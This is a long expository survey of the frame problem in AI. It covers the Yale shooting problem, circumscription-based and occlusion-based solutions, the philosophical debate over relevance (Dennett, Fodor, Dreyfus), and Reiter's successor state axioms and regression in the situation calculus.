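Baker and Ginsberg's *Temporal Projection and Explanation* uses a similar story, the murder mystery. Someone fires a gun at Fred and then waits, and Fred ends up dead. We don't know whether the gun was loaded at the start. The natural conclusion is that it was and that the shot killed him. Chronological minimisation instead prefers the later change, so Fred survives the shot and dies during the wait. Preferring earlier changes would put his death at the right moment, but we still couldn't conclude that the gun was loaded, because the axioms allow an unloaded gun to kill abnormally. Most practical problems mix prediction with explanation, so a reasoner could not simply switch between the two preferences.

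### Was logic at fault?

Non-monotonic logic was meant to be one simple extension of classical logic that would minimise the right things in every subject. Hanks and McDermott concluded from their story that if each new problem needs its own ordering, then the ordering explains the reasoning and has to be justified on other grounds. In their view, writing the ordering as a circumscription axiom adds little, because "the criteria are justifying the axiom rather than the other way around". They also complained that it is very hard to work out what follows from such axioms in a sizeable theory. The longer version of their paper, *Nonmonotonic Logic and Temporal Projection* (1987), set off a long debate.

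In *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"* (January 1986), McCarthy replied to an earlier report by Hanks and McDermott. He accepted that the problem was important, but was surprised that they drew such general conclusions from so little evidence. He thought all three logics might handle the story with better axioms, such as ones that treat causes as objects. To show that logic was inadequate, he argued, one would have to find a general property of the reasoning that logical systems lack, as researchers had done when they realised that common sense was non-monotonic and all existing logic was monotonic. He also denied that circumscription needs a unique minimal model. In his example, it rightly leaves open whether Nixon was a pacifist but still answers other questions about him.

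McCarthy turned out to be right about the axioms, but Hanks and McDermott's other complaint was harder to answer. If people keep adjusting the axioms until they predict Fred's death, that prediction is no evidence that the method will work on the next story.

### Minimising causes

Lifschitz (1987), in *Formal Theories of Action (Preliminary Report)*, followed the course that McCarthy had suggested. He used an ordinary form of circumscription and changed the axioms. Brian Haugh made a similar proposal in the same year. The theory lists causal connections:

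```
causes(load, loaded, true)
causes(shoot, alive, false)     precondition: loaded
```

A fluent changes only if an action succeeds and the theory contains a causal connection between that action and that fluent. We circumscribe the predicate "causes" instead of Ab. The theory lists no effects of waiting, so waiting causes nothing, the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. A model in which waiting unloads the gun isn't minimal, because it needs causes(wait, loaded, false) in addition to the two causal connections that every model must contain.

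The method works because "causes" has no argument for the situation. In the original axioms, Ab(alive, shoot, S2) holds only if the gun is loaded in S2, so a model can avoid this abnormality by changing what happens earlier. But causes(shoot, alive, false) holds whether or not anyone ever fires a loaded gun. The method also solves the murder mystery, because Fred's death needs a cause and the only explanation that adds no causal connection is that the gun was loaded. Reiter's successor state axioms later expressed the same assumption, that the listed causes are the only ones, without circumscription.

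Hanks and McDermott's objection was that non-monotonic logic had promised to let people write down simple, intuitive rules, and that these causal axioms were not intuitive. Baker and Ginsberg found a technical problem as well. Suppose we add the fluent dead, with the constraint that Fred is dead exactly when he is not alive. We would like to derive that shooting also causes dead to become true. But if the gun starts unloaded, there are two minimal ways to extend the list:

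- causes(shoot, dead, true), as intended;
- causes(load, alive, false) and causes(load, dead, true), so that loading the gun kills Fred. Then he is never alive when the gun is loaded, and a shot never has to make him dead.

Neither set of additions contains the other, so the tie returns. We could write causes(shoot, dead, true) into the theory, but then we would have to list every indirect effect by hand, which is the ramification problem. Later theories dealt with it by giving the constraints a causal direction.

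### Letting the result function vary

Andrew Baker, at Stanford, kept the Ab predicate but changed what could vary. McCarthy had let the facts in each situation vary and kept the function do fixed, so do(wait, S1) was always the same situation, though its contents could differ between models. Baker fixed the facts in each situation and let do vary, so the same action could lead to different situations in different models. He also assumed that there is a situation for every possible combination of fluent values, whether or not anyone ever reaches it.

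In the unloading model, waiting in S1 leads to a situation in which the gun is unloaded. But the model also contains a situation in which Fred is alive and the gun is loaded, for example S1 itself. If waiting is changed to lead there instead, the abnormality (loaded, wait, S1) disappears. No new one takes its place, because shooting in that situation was already abnormal. The new model has strictly fewer abnormalities, so the unloading model was not minimal. In the original version, the abnormality for shooting arose only if the gun stayed loaded, so unloading the gun replaced one abnormality with another. Here the abnormality for shooting is present either way, so unloading the gun only adds one.

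Baker first presented the method in 1989 and later revised it for *Nonmonotonic Reasoning in the Framework of Situation Calculus*. Its drawback is that if waiting can lead back to S1, then do(wait, S1) and S1 may be the same situation, which conflicts with the usual assumption that different names stand for different things. The two cannot be the same in Reiter's version of the calculus, where a situation is a history and waiting always makes the history longer.

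Baker and Ginsberg proposed a variant that avoids this. They attach abnormality to states, such as [alive, loaded], rather than to situations, arguing that whether an action has an unusual effect should not depend on how the situation came about. Every state describes some situation, so shooting in [alive, loaded] is abnormal in every model. Unloading the gun by waiting would add another abnormality. In the murder mystery, any death that doesn't involve a loaded gun would also add one, so the gun must have been loaded.

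The user has to specify a set of fluents that describes each state completely, which Baker and Ginsberg acknowledged was fairly restrictive. Constraints also make some states impossible, such as one with two blocks in the same place. Baker and Ginsberg therefore minimised the set of inconsistent states first, so that circumscription rules out only the states that the constraints forbid. The method then handles simple indirect effects. For example, it follows that a moved block is no longer in its old place, though no axiom for moving includes this.

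Minimising change gives the wrong result for some nondeterministic actions. Suppose someone tosses a coin that shows heads, and we know only that it will then show heads or tails. If it stays heads, nothing has changed and nothing is abnormal. Plain minimisation, chronological minimisation and Baker's method therefore all imply that a tossed coin never turns over.

### Sandewall's assessments

By the end of the 1980s, researchers had repeatedly proposed methods that gave the right answer to the Yale shooting problem, and others had found stories for which those methods gave wrong answers. Baker and Ginsberg remarked that most of the refutations had taken place over coffee tables. Erik Sandewall, at Linköping in Sweden, thought that testing a logic on a handful of stories could not show how reliable it was. In *Features and Fluents* (1994), he set out to prove which class of problems each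 method handles correctly.

To do this he needed a definition of the right answer that did not depend on any of the methods. He started from a model of the world in which each action, begun in a given state, has a set of possible courses. Running a story's actions through this model yields every history that could occur. The reasoner is given a scenario description, which *Embracing Occlusion in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions* describes as a partial specification of the initial state and other states, combined with some of the actions and their timing. The intended models of a scenario are the possible histories that fit this description. A method is correct for a class of scenarios if it selects exactly the intended models for every scenario in the class.

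Classes differ in what they allow, such as actions with several outcomes or observations made after the start. Chronological minimisation is safe if the initial state is fully known, the scenario has no later observations, and each action has a single outcome with every effect listed. The stolen car example fails these conditions because it adds a later observation, and the coin example fails them because its action has two outcomes.

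*PMON+ Fluent Logic* (1996) builds on the logic PMON, which is correct for a much wider class that Sandewall labelled K-IA. In this class the reasoner has accurate and complete knowledge of the actions (K), fluents obey the law of inertia (I), and actions may have alternative outcomes (A). Observations may come at any time. PMON is based on occlusion, which is permission to change. The description of an action specifies which fluents it occludes, and a fluent can change only when something occludes it.

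The method has two separate steps. For each conceivable course of events, it first determines from the action descriptions alone which fluents are occluded and when, and assumes that there is no other occlusion. It then discards every course in which a fluent changes without occlusion, or which conflicts with an observation. In the shooting story, loading occludes "loaded", and a shot from a loaded gun occludes "alive". Waiting occludes nothing, so the method discards every course in which the gun unloads itself during the pause. Fred dies in all the remaining courses. Tossing a coin occludes the side it shows, so the method keeps courses with either result. The method thus minimises occlusion, which is permission to change, and does not penalise the changes that occlusion permits.

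With PMON, the stolen car problem leads to a contradiction. The car was there in the morning and is gone in the evening, but if waiting is the only action in the description, PMON does not allow the car's location to change. The problem lies outside K-IA because the reasoner doesn't know about the theft. To explain the missing car, she would have to consider actions that are not in the description, and the proof of correctness does not cover that kind of reasoning.

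## The frame problem in philosophy, 1978 to now

The methods that Sandewall assessed start from a short story and a description of what each action in it does. Philosophers became interested in an agent more like a person, with beliefs about many subjects and no list of which beliefs each action affects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first significant mention of the frame problem in philosophy was by Daniel Dennett in 1978. He asked how a creature with many beliefs can update them when it acts, so that they stay "roughly faithful to the world". In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor similarly asked how a robot's program determines which beliefs to re-evaluate once the robot has started to do something.

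McCarthy and Hayes knew that looking up a telephone number leaves the telephone where it was. Their difficulty was how to state such facts briefly in logic. Dennett and Fodor asked how an agent finds out which of its beliefs an action might affect, and neither put the question in terms of logic.

### Three robots and a bomb

Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) introduces the frame problem with a fable. A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this but has not inferred that pulling the wagon out will also bring out the bomb.

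Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off just after R1D1 has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, as it begins to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels. The next model, R2D1, labels implications as relevant or irrelevant and ignores the irrelevant ones. Its bomb goes off while it is still outside the room, adding to its list of thousands of implications to ignore.

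R2D1 fails because it must derive an implication before it can label it irrelevant. Dennett quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's argument that adding axioms about relevance to a classical theory only makes the problem worse. Classical logic is monotonic, so the system still produces all the unwanted theorems, along with statements that they are irrelevant.

Minsky's argument does not apply to non-monotonic logic. Dennett accepted that this logic might be part of a solution, but doubted that people use anything like the procedures of circumscription. He called such designs "cognitive wheels" because wheels are excellent technology that animals don't have.

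Dennett supposed that R1D1 knew the probability of every effect of its action, including 0.7864 that the wheels would make a noise and 0.997 that the bomb would stay on the wagon. The robot would still have to find the fact about the bomb among all the others before the bomb exploded. He therefore denied that the frame problem is induction, the problem of what to believe about unobserved cases given the evidence. An agent that had solved induction could still fail to find the right belief in time. James Fetzer later argued that the frame problem is an instance of induction, because both require us to justify some inferences about the future over others. Hayes rejected this.

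### Three questions with one name

The AI researchers protested that this had little to do with their problem. Hayes wrote that Fodor "doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". Sperber and Wilson quote the remark with some sympathy in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory* (1996). In his encyclopedia entry *Frame Problem*, the philosopher Eric Lormand reports the same complaint from Drew McDermott.

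In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), McCarthy proposed keeping the name "frame problem" for the narrow problem and inventing another for the general one. He agreed with McDermott that non-monotonic reasoning had essentially solved the narrow problem. That was premature, since Hanks and McDermott published the Yale shooting problem the following year.

Dennett knew that he was borrowing the term. Hayes had described the broader problem to him as "the whole pudding", and Dennett thought it deserved the name if solutions to the narrow problem only moved the difficulty elsewhere. But there are at least three questions here, and an answer to one need not answer the others:

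- The logical question is how to state what an action leaves unchanged without a frame axiom for each case.
- The computational question is how to work out the results of an action without examining every belief.
- The epistemological question is how an agent determines which of its beliefs an action bears on, when any of them might turn out to matter.

In *Framing the Frame Problem*, Lormand (1991) argues that the logical question is not just a special case of the question about relevance. A computer whose only task was to report everything it could about the effects of an event would never face Dennett's difficulty, because no effect would be irrelevant to it. It would still need to infer that the wagon keeps its colour when someone pulls it. Conversely, a non-effect can be highly relevant. R1's plan, for example, depends on the battery staying on the wagon as it rolls.

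### Letting sleeping dogs lie

Suppose a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard. Its database records the cup's location, the temperature of the room, the colour of the teapot and many other facts. If the database held as many facts as a person knows, checking them all each time the robot moved an arm would take far too long.

Most symbolic AI programs avoid the check by changing only the entries for things the action alters and leaving the rest alone. McDermott called this the "sleeping dog" strategy, a name Lormand credits to the philosopher John Haugeland. The add and delete lists of STRIPS are one version of it. Lormand describes another, in which the program stores each fact with a time interval, such as "the bomb is on the wagon from time 1 onward". This entry covers times 2, 3 and 100, so the program leaves it unchanged until someone takes the bomb off the wagon, and then replaces "onward"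 with an end point.

McDermott doubted that logic could be as efficient, because a proof seemed to need a separate step to carry each fact past each action. McCarthy (1987) replied in *The Frame Problem Today* with the example of a robot that performs 1,000 actions and then needs to know whether a block is still red. If the theory can refer only to individual actions and fluents, the proof may take 1,000 steps. If it can also refer to sets of them, it can contain the general theorem that any sequence of block movements affects only the locations of blocks, and one step then covers the whole sequence. McCarthy admitted that no shortcut would exist if it were completely random which actions affected which fluents, but people could not see the answer at a glance in that case either.

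The sleeping dog strategy works only as well as its information about what an action changes. In Dennett's midnight snack example, he carries a plate of turkey to his chair. A program that updates only what his description of the action mentions will still represent the turkey as being in the kitchen. This is the ramification problem. Logicians have made progress on it by writing general laws that connect the position of a container with that of its contents. Fodor objects that no set of such laws could ever be complete.

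Lormand argues that this is no fault of the strategy. He distinguishes being smart, which depends on how a system stores and processes its information, from being well informed, which depends on whether the information is true and covers enough. The sleeping dog strategy only has to let a system skip whatever it *believes* is unchanged. A system that doesn't know that food moves with the plate needs to learn more about plates. This defence seems right, but it leaves open how a system could come to know which of its many beliefs are relevant to the case in front of it.

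### Anything might be relevant

Fodor thought that no one had any idea how to answer that. His argument starts from a comparison with science, where a fact from any field may turn out to confirm or undermine a theory in another. He held that the same is true of the consequences of an action, and Dennett's fable illustrates why. R1D1 wasted its time on the colour of the walls and the turning of the wheels. But as Lormand points out, the number of turns would matter if the squeaking of the wheels could set off the bomb, and the colour of the walls would matter if it camouflaged the door. Fodor's argument is holistic in the sense that whether a fact is relevant depends on other facts, and there is no limit in advance on which ones.

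Fodor called a mental process informationally encapsulated if it can use only a restricted part of what the person knows. Vision is largely like this, which is why an optical illusion persists even when the viewer knows it is one. Deciding what to believe is unencapsulated, because any belief may bear on it. Fodor concluded that this was a fundamental barrier to explaining it as computation. A program that consults every belief never finishes, so it must consult only some of them, and it then needs a way to choose which. He called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

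A fast index could explain how a mind quickly retrieves what it knows about a topic, but not how it works out which topics to think about. A search engine can find every page containing both "banana" and "mandolin" among billions in a fraction of a second, without restricting the search to any part of the web. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this comparison and answers that someone has to type in the two words.

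Another reply is to write rules that specify what is relevant in each context. When the robot is making tea, taking out the cup matters because the robot can now pour tea into it. When it is cleaning the cupboard, taking out the cup matters because it leaves a patch of shelf bare. The robot then has to recognise which context it is in. Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, argued that it can do so only by picking out the relevant features of its surroundings, and that these are relevant only within some broader context, which it must also recognise. The result is a "regress of contexts". Michael Wheeler takes up the argument, and his *Cognition in Context* (2008) defines the frame problem itself as the difficulty of explaining, without magic, how a system can be sensitive to relevance that depends on context.

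A defender of such rules can answer that the regress ends in contexts that the robot recognises directly. This approach has worked in chess and small artificial worlds, where the designers know beforehand everything that could be relevant. Dreyfus and Wheeler reply that people cope with an open-ended range of contexts, so success in closed ones is weak evidence for the approach.

### Good enough thinking

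People also miss things, and McDermott argued that we should not ask more of a machine. On this view rationality is bounded, meaning that a sensible agent takes into account the time and effort thinking requires and stops before it has considered everything.

Sperber and Wilson make this argument against Fodor with the example of choosing a dinner for Granny. You remember that she likes Italian food and raves about a restaurant known for its osso bucco, so you buy veal. You don't go through everything else you know about her tastes, including her remark that you can't get good veal anymore. If rationality required using all the relevant evidence, this choice would be irrational, and so would nearly every other choice people make, because people don't meet Fodor's standard.

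In its place they propose that information is more relevant the more it changes one's beliefs and the less effort it takes to process. The mind starts with whatever is easiest to notice and remember, and gives up a line of thought when the returns diminish. Several lines of thought always compete for attention, so Hamlet's question has an answer in principle, which is to stop pursuing one line when another seems likely to yield more.

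Fodor objected that this kind of proposal shifts the question. Thinking must stop somewhere, but this does not explain how the mind stops in the right place. He has a point, because a random cut-off would take just as little effort, and people do far better than chance.

Sperber and Wilson offer some explanation of this. Evolution and learning have made people attend to sudden noises, moving objects and their own children, which tend to matter, and seeing a snake brings to mind what one knows about snakes. If they are right, this also stops Dreyfus's regress, because someone can turn towards a loud noise without first classifying the situation. But they acknowledge that they have no theory of their own about how memory is organised, and much of the success to be explained depends on that.

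Lormand notes that R1D1 reasons only forwards, from its plan to whatever follows, and argues that a better robot would also reason backwards from its goal. To save the battery, the battery and the bomb must end up far apart, so the robot checks only how pulling the wagon affects the positions of those two objects. It finds the rule that things on a wagon move with it, and rejects the plan without considering the walls. When too many rules apply, it first tries those that are generally the most reliable, the most likely to apply or the most useful. The ranking has to come from experience or from the programmers, and Lormand considers this no more mysterious than finding out the shapes of objects. For a follower of Fodor, though, the ability to rank what is likely to matter is what needs explaining.

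### Fridgeons

In 1987 Fodor also attacked the law of inertia, which is usually justified by the claim that most things stay the same when someone acts. Some actions, such as setting off a bomb in a room, are obvious exceptions, but Fodor worried mainly about what counts as a thing that changes. He defined a *fridgeon* as any particle that exists at a time when his fridge is on, so switching on the fridge turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon. If facts about fridgeons count, switching on the fridge changes more facts than anyone could list, and a program that examines only the facts that change still has far too many to examine.

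Murray Shanahan, a logician who wrote a book on the frame problem, replied that logic can represent the effect on fridgeons without difficulty. One way is a definition that holds in every situation s:

fridgeon(x, s) ↔ particle(x) ∧ on(fridge, s).

Switching on the fridge changes one fluent, on(fridge), and whether a particle is a fridgeon then follows from the definition. Lormand describes how a program could use the definition this way. It keeps the definition in a dictionary, separate from its database of facts, works out whether a given particle is a fridgeon only when someone asks, and then erases the result.

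Shanahan's reply answers the logical question, but Fodor was asking why inertia is reasonable at all. His question resembles a puzzle that Nelson Goodman published in 1954. Call something "grue" if it is green and the time is before some future moment t, or if it is blue and the time is after t. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. The evidence therefore seems to support "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green", although the first implies that emeralds will be blue after t. Goodman concluded that induction works only with the right predicates, and Fodor argued that the same is true of inertia.

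The room with the door and the lamp shows how a bad choice of fluents can lead to a false prediction. Suppose we replace the fluent "the door is open" with *match*, which is true if the door is open and the lamp on, or the door closed and the lamp off. Lamp and match together distinguish the same four states as before. If the door is open and the lamp is on, match is true. Someone then presses the switch and the lamp goes off. By the law of inertia match stays true, and since match is true and the lamp is off only when the door is closed, the theory predicts that pressing the switch closes the door.

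Lormand's remedy for odd predicates is to apply inertia only to basic concepts and treat the rest as defined. This deals with *match* if *door* and *lamp* are basic, because *match* is then *door* ↔ *lamp*. But *door* is also *match* ↔ *lamp*, so someone who started from *match* and *lamp* could call *door* the defined one. Logic alone does not favour either choice. Sperber and Wilson suggest considering how useful a concept is. Nothing further follows from a particle's being a fridgeon, whereas food in a fridge keeps longer and tastes different. Useful concepts usually belong to a roughly true theory of what causes what. In the example, the relevant causal fact is that the switch is wired to the lamp and not to the door.

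### Where the dispute stands

The logical question is more or less settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts several adequate solutions, of which Reiter's successor state axioms are among the best known. Fodor's and Dreyfus's objections don't apply to a logician who only wants to build useful programs, since the logician chooses the fluents and writes down the effects. McCarthy wanted more. In 1987 he wrote that the frame problem can be avoided in various ways when the set of fluents is fixed, and that the hard case is a system that can be told about new fluents one at a time and fit them in with what it knows. On this point he was closer to the philosophers than the quarrel over the name suggests.

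The epistemological question remains open. It is most pressing for those who, like Fodor, take thinking to consist of inferences over sentence-like representations. Dreyfus and Wheeler blame the problem on that assumption and draw on Martin Heidegger's account of everyday skill to replace it. Wheeler looks to the robots of Rodney Brooks, which respond to their surroundings without a detailed inner model. Dreyfus objected that these robots respond only to fixed features and so "finesse rather than solve the frame problem". He preferred Walter Freeman's work on the dynamics of the brain, in which past experience shapes the patterns that neural activity settles into. He did not explain how such a brain works out what is relevant in an unfamiliar case. Some philosophers argue that the problem arises for neural networks too.

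Others still treat the mind as computational but propose a different architecture. Shanahan and Bernard Baars proposed that many specialised processes work in parallel, each assessing relevance, and that the winning contributions are broadcast to all the others. In *On Fodor's Problem*, Carruthers suggests that sentences of natural language combine the results of separate mental modules, while a generator of new sentences supplies suppositions to test. Both proposals remove the need for a single process that surveys all of a person's beliefs. However, they still depend on the specialised processes assessing relevance well, and neither explains in detail how the processes come to do so.

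## Reiter's solution: successor state axioms, 1987 to 1999

Circumscription replaces frame axioms with a preference for models in which little changes, but the Yale shooting problem had shown that the right preference is hard to choose. In 1987 Andrew Haas proposed a simpler method within ordinary first-order logic. For each kind of change, he wrote an axiom naming the actions that could have caused it.

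Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, developed the method and called such axioms explanation closure. One of his examples, adapted from Haas, is a robot that can stop holding an object only by putting it down or dropping it:

holding(x, s) ∧ ¬holding(x, do(a, s)) → a = putdown(x) ∨ a = drop(x).

Suppose the robot is holding object B and walks across the room. We can prove by contradiction that it still holds B afterwards. If it didn't, then by the axiom, walking must have been the action of putting B down or dropping it, but walking is a different action from both. The same proof works if the robot paints a wall or opens a door, whereas old-style frame axioms would require a separate axiom for each of those actions.

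Schubert argued that closure axioms take about as much space as the effect axioms, because few actions change any given fluent, while any given action leaves many fluents unchanged. He admitted that this argument was intuitive and empirical, and it depends on the kind of effect axioms people naturally write.

Closure axioms also avoid a mistake caused by minimising change. Suppose that a dropped object breaks if it is fragile, and that the robot drops a cup that may or may not be fragile. Minimising change implies that the cup doesn't break, and therefore that it wasn't fragile. If we instead adopt the closure axiom that objects break only when the robot drops them, we can't infer whether the cup breaks, which is the sensible result. We can also infer from this axiom that if a cup breaks after a single unknown action, the robot dropped it.

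### Deriving the axiom

Haas and Schubert had compact axioms, but someone had to devise each one by hand. Edwin Pednault, who was designing a planning language in the same years, had a systematic method. For each action and fluent, he wrote down the exact conditions under which the action makes the fluent true and under which it makes the fluent false. If these conditions are complete, the frame axioms follow mechanically, because a true fluent stays true unless the condition for making it false holds. But this still gives two frame axioms for every pair of an action and a fluent, which is too many.

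Reiter (1991) combined the two methods in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*. He took the effect conditions from Pednault and borrowed Haas and Schubert's idea of a single axiom that covers all actions.

Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, goes through the derivation for a world of blocks. Let on(x, y, s) mean that block x is on block y, and clear(y, s) that nothing is on y. The action move(x, z) puts block x on block z, and toTable(x) puts it on the table. There are three effect axioms for "clear":

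```
(1)  on(x, y, s) → clear(y, do(toTable(x), s))
(2)  on(x, y, s) → clear(y, do(move(x, z), s))
(3)  ¬clear(y, do(move(x, y), s))
```

The derivation begins by collecting the conditions. Axioms 1 and 2 both describe ways for y to become clear, so we can merge them into one condition, γ+(y, a, s), which is true if action a takes away a block that was on y:

γ+(y, a, s) = ∃x [on(x, y, s) ∧ (a = toTable(x) ∨ ∃z a = move(x, z))].

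Axiom 3 gives the condition for y to stop being clear, which is that a puts a block on it:

γ−(y, a, s) = ∃x a = move(x, y).

Next, we assume that these conditions are complete. If y was not clear before a and is clear afterwards, γ+ must have held. If y was clear before and is not clear afterwards, γ− must have held. These are two explanation closure axioms, which we obtained from the effect axioms without devising them separately.

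Finally, we assume that γ+ and γ− never hold together, since otherwise the effect axioms would contradict each other. This needs checking, because in the blocks example move(x, y) satisfies both conditions when x is already on y. The action is impossible in that case, since y must be clear before x can be put on it. Adding z ≠ y to γ+ removes the conflict.

For any fluent F there are now three cases:

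- If γ+ holds, F is true after the action, by the positive effect axioms.
- If γ− holds, F is false after the action, by the negative effect axioms.
- If neither holds, F keeps its value, because by the closure axioms any change would require one of them.

One formula covers all three. It is the successor state axiom for F:

F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ+(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ−(a, s)).

In the blocks example, y is clear after an action exactly when either the action removes a block from y, or y was already clear and the action puts nothing on it.

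### How much it saves

A theory with A actions and F fluents needs F successor state axioms and A axioms stating when each action is possible. Soutchanski compares this total of F + A with the 2·F·A frame axioms that may otherwise be necessary, because each action may need two axioms per fluent, one for the fluent staying true and one for it staying false. With 100 actions and 500 fluents, 600 axioms replace up to 100,000. A successor state axiom is short if few actions affect its fluent.

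The saving depends on the variable a, which ranges over all actions. The situation calculus allows such a variable because it treats actions as objects, like blocks and people. If the language had only names for actions and no variable, we would have to write the axiom for "clear" once for each action, including painting, whistling and opening the door. With the variable, adding an action unrelated to blocks requires no change to the axiom.

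The theory also needs to include the fact that different action names stand for different actions. Otherwise walking might turn out to be the same action as dropping, and the proof about the robot would fail. These unique names axioms have two forms:

```
move(x, y) ≠ toTable(z)
move(x, y) = move(x′, y′) → x = x′ ∧ y = y′
```

The total of 600 leaves out the unique names axioms, one for each of the 4,950 pairs among 100 actions. But these all follow one pattern, so a program can treat different terms as different actions without storing the axioms.

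If someone later adds an action that affects an existing fluent, that fluent's successor state axiom becomes false and needs replacing. For example, the axiom for colour fails once we add the action of dropping an object into a pot of paint. Schubert had replied to the same complaint about closure axioms that enriching a theory also makes its effect axioms false, for example when a painter turns out to need a brush of the right size, and that nobody refuses to write effect axioms for that reason. Reiter's method makes the revision easier, because we can add the new effect axiom to the list and derive the successor state axiom again.

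This derivation uses the default assumption that nothing changes without a known cause. In *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, McIlraith (1997) proved that when the theory has no laws that produce indirect effects, a form of circumscription applied to the effect axioms yields exactly Reiter's successor state axioms. One can therefore regard them as the result of doing the non-monotonic reasoning once, in advance. All later reasoning with them is classical deduction.

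### The shooting story again

For the Yale shooting story, only loading makes "loaded" true, and nothing in the story makes it false. Nothing makes "alive" true, and only a shot from a loaded gun makes it false. The two successor state axioms are:

```
loaded(do(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ loaded(s)
alive(do(a, s))  ↔ alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ loaded(s))
```

Fred is alive in S0. Let S1, S2 and S3 again be the situations after loading, waiting and shooting.

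1. The gun is loaded in S1, because the action was load. Fred is still alive, because load is not shoot.
2. The gun is loaded in S2, because it was loaded in S1. Fred is still alive, because wait is not shoot.
3. Fred is not alive in S3, because the action was shoot and the gun was loaded in S2.

Each step is an ordinary deduction, so Fred is dead in every model of the axioms. The interpretation in which the gun becomes unloaded during the pause violates the axiom for "loaded", so it is no longer a model. The conclusion requires no preference among models and holds whether or not the gun was already loaded in S0.

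Schubert (1994), in *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite*, solved the story with closure axioms in a logic with explicit times. He found that the reasoner also has to assume that nobody did anything else between the loading and the shot. Schubert imagined adding to the story that another action either did or did not take place in the pause. This is a tautology, but after reading it most people would no longer be sure that the gun is loaded. He concluded that the assumption comes from how people tell stories, since a narrator who leaves out the unloading of the gun is misleading us. The situation calculus builds the assumption into its notation, because the term do(shoot, do(wait, do(load, S0))) names the situation that results from exactly these three actions.

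### Situations as histories

The step from S1 to S2 also shows how Reiter's situations differ from McCarthy's. Waiting changes no fluent, so S1 and S2 have the same state, but they are different situations because one more action has happened in S2. In a 1997 debate in the Electronic News Journal on Reasoning about Actions and Change, Reiter insisted that a situation is a finite sequence of actions: "It's not a state, it's not a snapshot, it's a history."

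Four foundational axioms, which are the same for every subject, make this precise. Here s ⊏ s′ means that history s is an earlier part of history s′:

```
(1)  do(a, s) = do(a′, s′) → a = a′ ∧ s = s′
(2)  ¬(s ⊏ S0)
(3)  s ⊏ do(a, s′) ↔ s ⊏ s′ ∨ s = s′
(4)  for every property P:
     P(S0) ∧ ∀a∀s(P(s) → P(do(a, s))) → ∀s P(s)
```

Two situations are the same only if they result from the same action in the same previous situation (axiom 1), and no situation comes before S0 (axiom 2). Axiom 3 defines "earlier" step by step, and axiom 4 limits situations to those reachable from S0 by a finite number of actions. These axioms resemble those for the natural numbers, with S0 in place of zero, except that a number has one successor and a situation has one for each action. The situations therefore form a tree rooted at S0 whose branches never rejoin.

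Some branches of the tree describe histories that could not happen, such as dropping an object that one is not holding. A precondition axiom for each action defines the predicate Poss, which picks out the possible steps:

Poss(move(x, y), s) ↔ clear(x, s) ∧ clear(y, s) ∧ x ≠ y.

A situation is executable if every action in it was possible when it was performed. The double arrow in the precondition axiom means that only a covered block can prevent the move, which is a strong claim. Soutchanski describes this as ignoring all the "minor" qualifications. This choice sets the qualification problem aside, whereas the successor state axioms do deal with the frame problem.

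Axiom 4 lets us prove things about all histories. For instance, suppose that in S0 no block has two blocks on top of it. A block can only move onto a clear block, so no possible action can put a second block on top of another. It follows by axiom 4 that no block has two blocks on top of it in any executable situation.

When Hector Levesque, Fiora Pirri and Reiter submitted *Foundations for the Situation Calculus* to the Electronic Transactions on Artificial Intelligence, McCarthy and Hayes, who had introduced the original calculus, objected in the public review to the use of their word "situation" for a history. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but if situations are histories, a formula can refer to what happened earlier as well as to how things stand now. However, Baker's solution to the shooting problem is then no longer available.

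A basic action theory consists of the foundational axioms, successor state axioms, precondition axioms, unique names axioms and a description of S0. Pirri and Reiter proved in 1999 that such a theory has a model if and only if the description of S0 and the unique names axioms together have one. So if these two parts are consistent, adding the other axioms cannot introduce a contradiction.

### Regression

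Regression determines whether a statement is true after a given sequence of actions by working backwards from the statement. This avoids starting from S0 and deriving everything that holds after each action. A successor state axiom has a fluent in do(a, s) on the left and only conditions on s on the right, so replacing the left side by the right removes one action from the statement. We do the same with each part of a compound formula, and replace Poss by its definition wherever it occurs. When the statement mentions only S0, we check whether it follows from the facts about S0.

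As an example, take the murder mystery, in which someone fires the gun and then waits. The question is whether Fred is alive at the end:

```
     alive(do(wait, do(shoot, S0)))
 ↔   alive(do(shoot, S0)) ∧ ¬(wait = shoot ∧ loaded(do(shoot, S0)))
 ↔   alive(do(shoot, S0))                      since wait ≠ shoot
 ↔   alive(S0) ∧ ¬(shoot = shoot ∧ loaded(S0))
 ↔   alive(S0) ∧ ¬loaded(S0)
```

Fred is alive at the end exactly when he was alive at the start and the gun was not loaded. If we know only that he was alive at the start, we can't tell whether he is alive at the end. If we then learn that he is dead at the end, we can conclude that the gun was loaded, which chronological minimisation did not let us do. In terms of states, the last line describes the pre-image of "alive" under the two actions. The weak and strong pre-images are the same here because the actions are deterministic and,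 in this small theory, always possible.

Regression can also test whether a sequence of actions is possible. In Soutchanski's example of a student records system, partly based on Reiter's slides, Bill registers for a course, drops it, and then drops it again. A student can drop a course only if she is enrolled in it, so the second drop requires Bill to be enrolled after the first. By the successor state axiom for enrolment, a student is enrolled in a course after an action if and only if the action registers her for it, or she was enrolled before and the action does not drop it. The first drop satisfies neither condition, so the requirement reduces to "false" and the system can reject the sequence without executing it.

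The completeness result in Reiter's title concerns this procedure. In the general form that Pirri and Reiter published in 1999, a statement about named actions starting from S0 follows from the whole theory if and only if its regressed form follows from the description of S0 and the unique names axioms. Regression is therefore sound and complete for such statements. It also removes the foundational axioms from the calculation. This matters because axiom 4 quantifies over properties, which makes it second-order, and no proof procedure can be complete for second-order logic.

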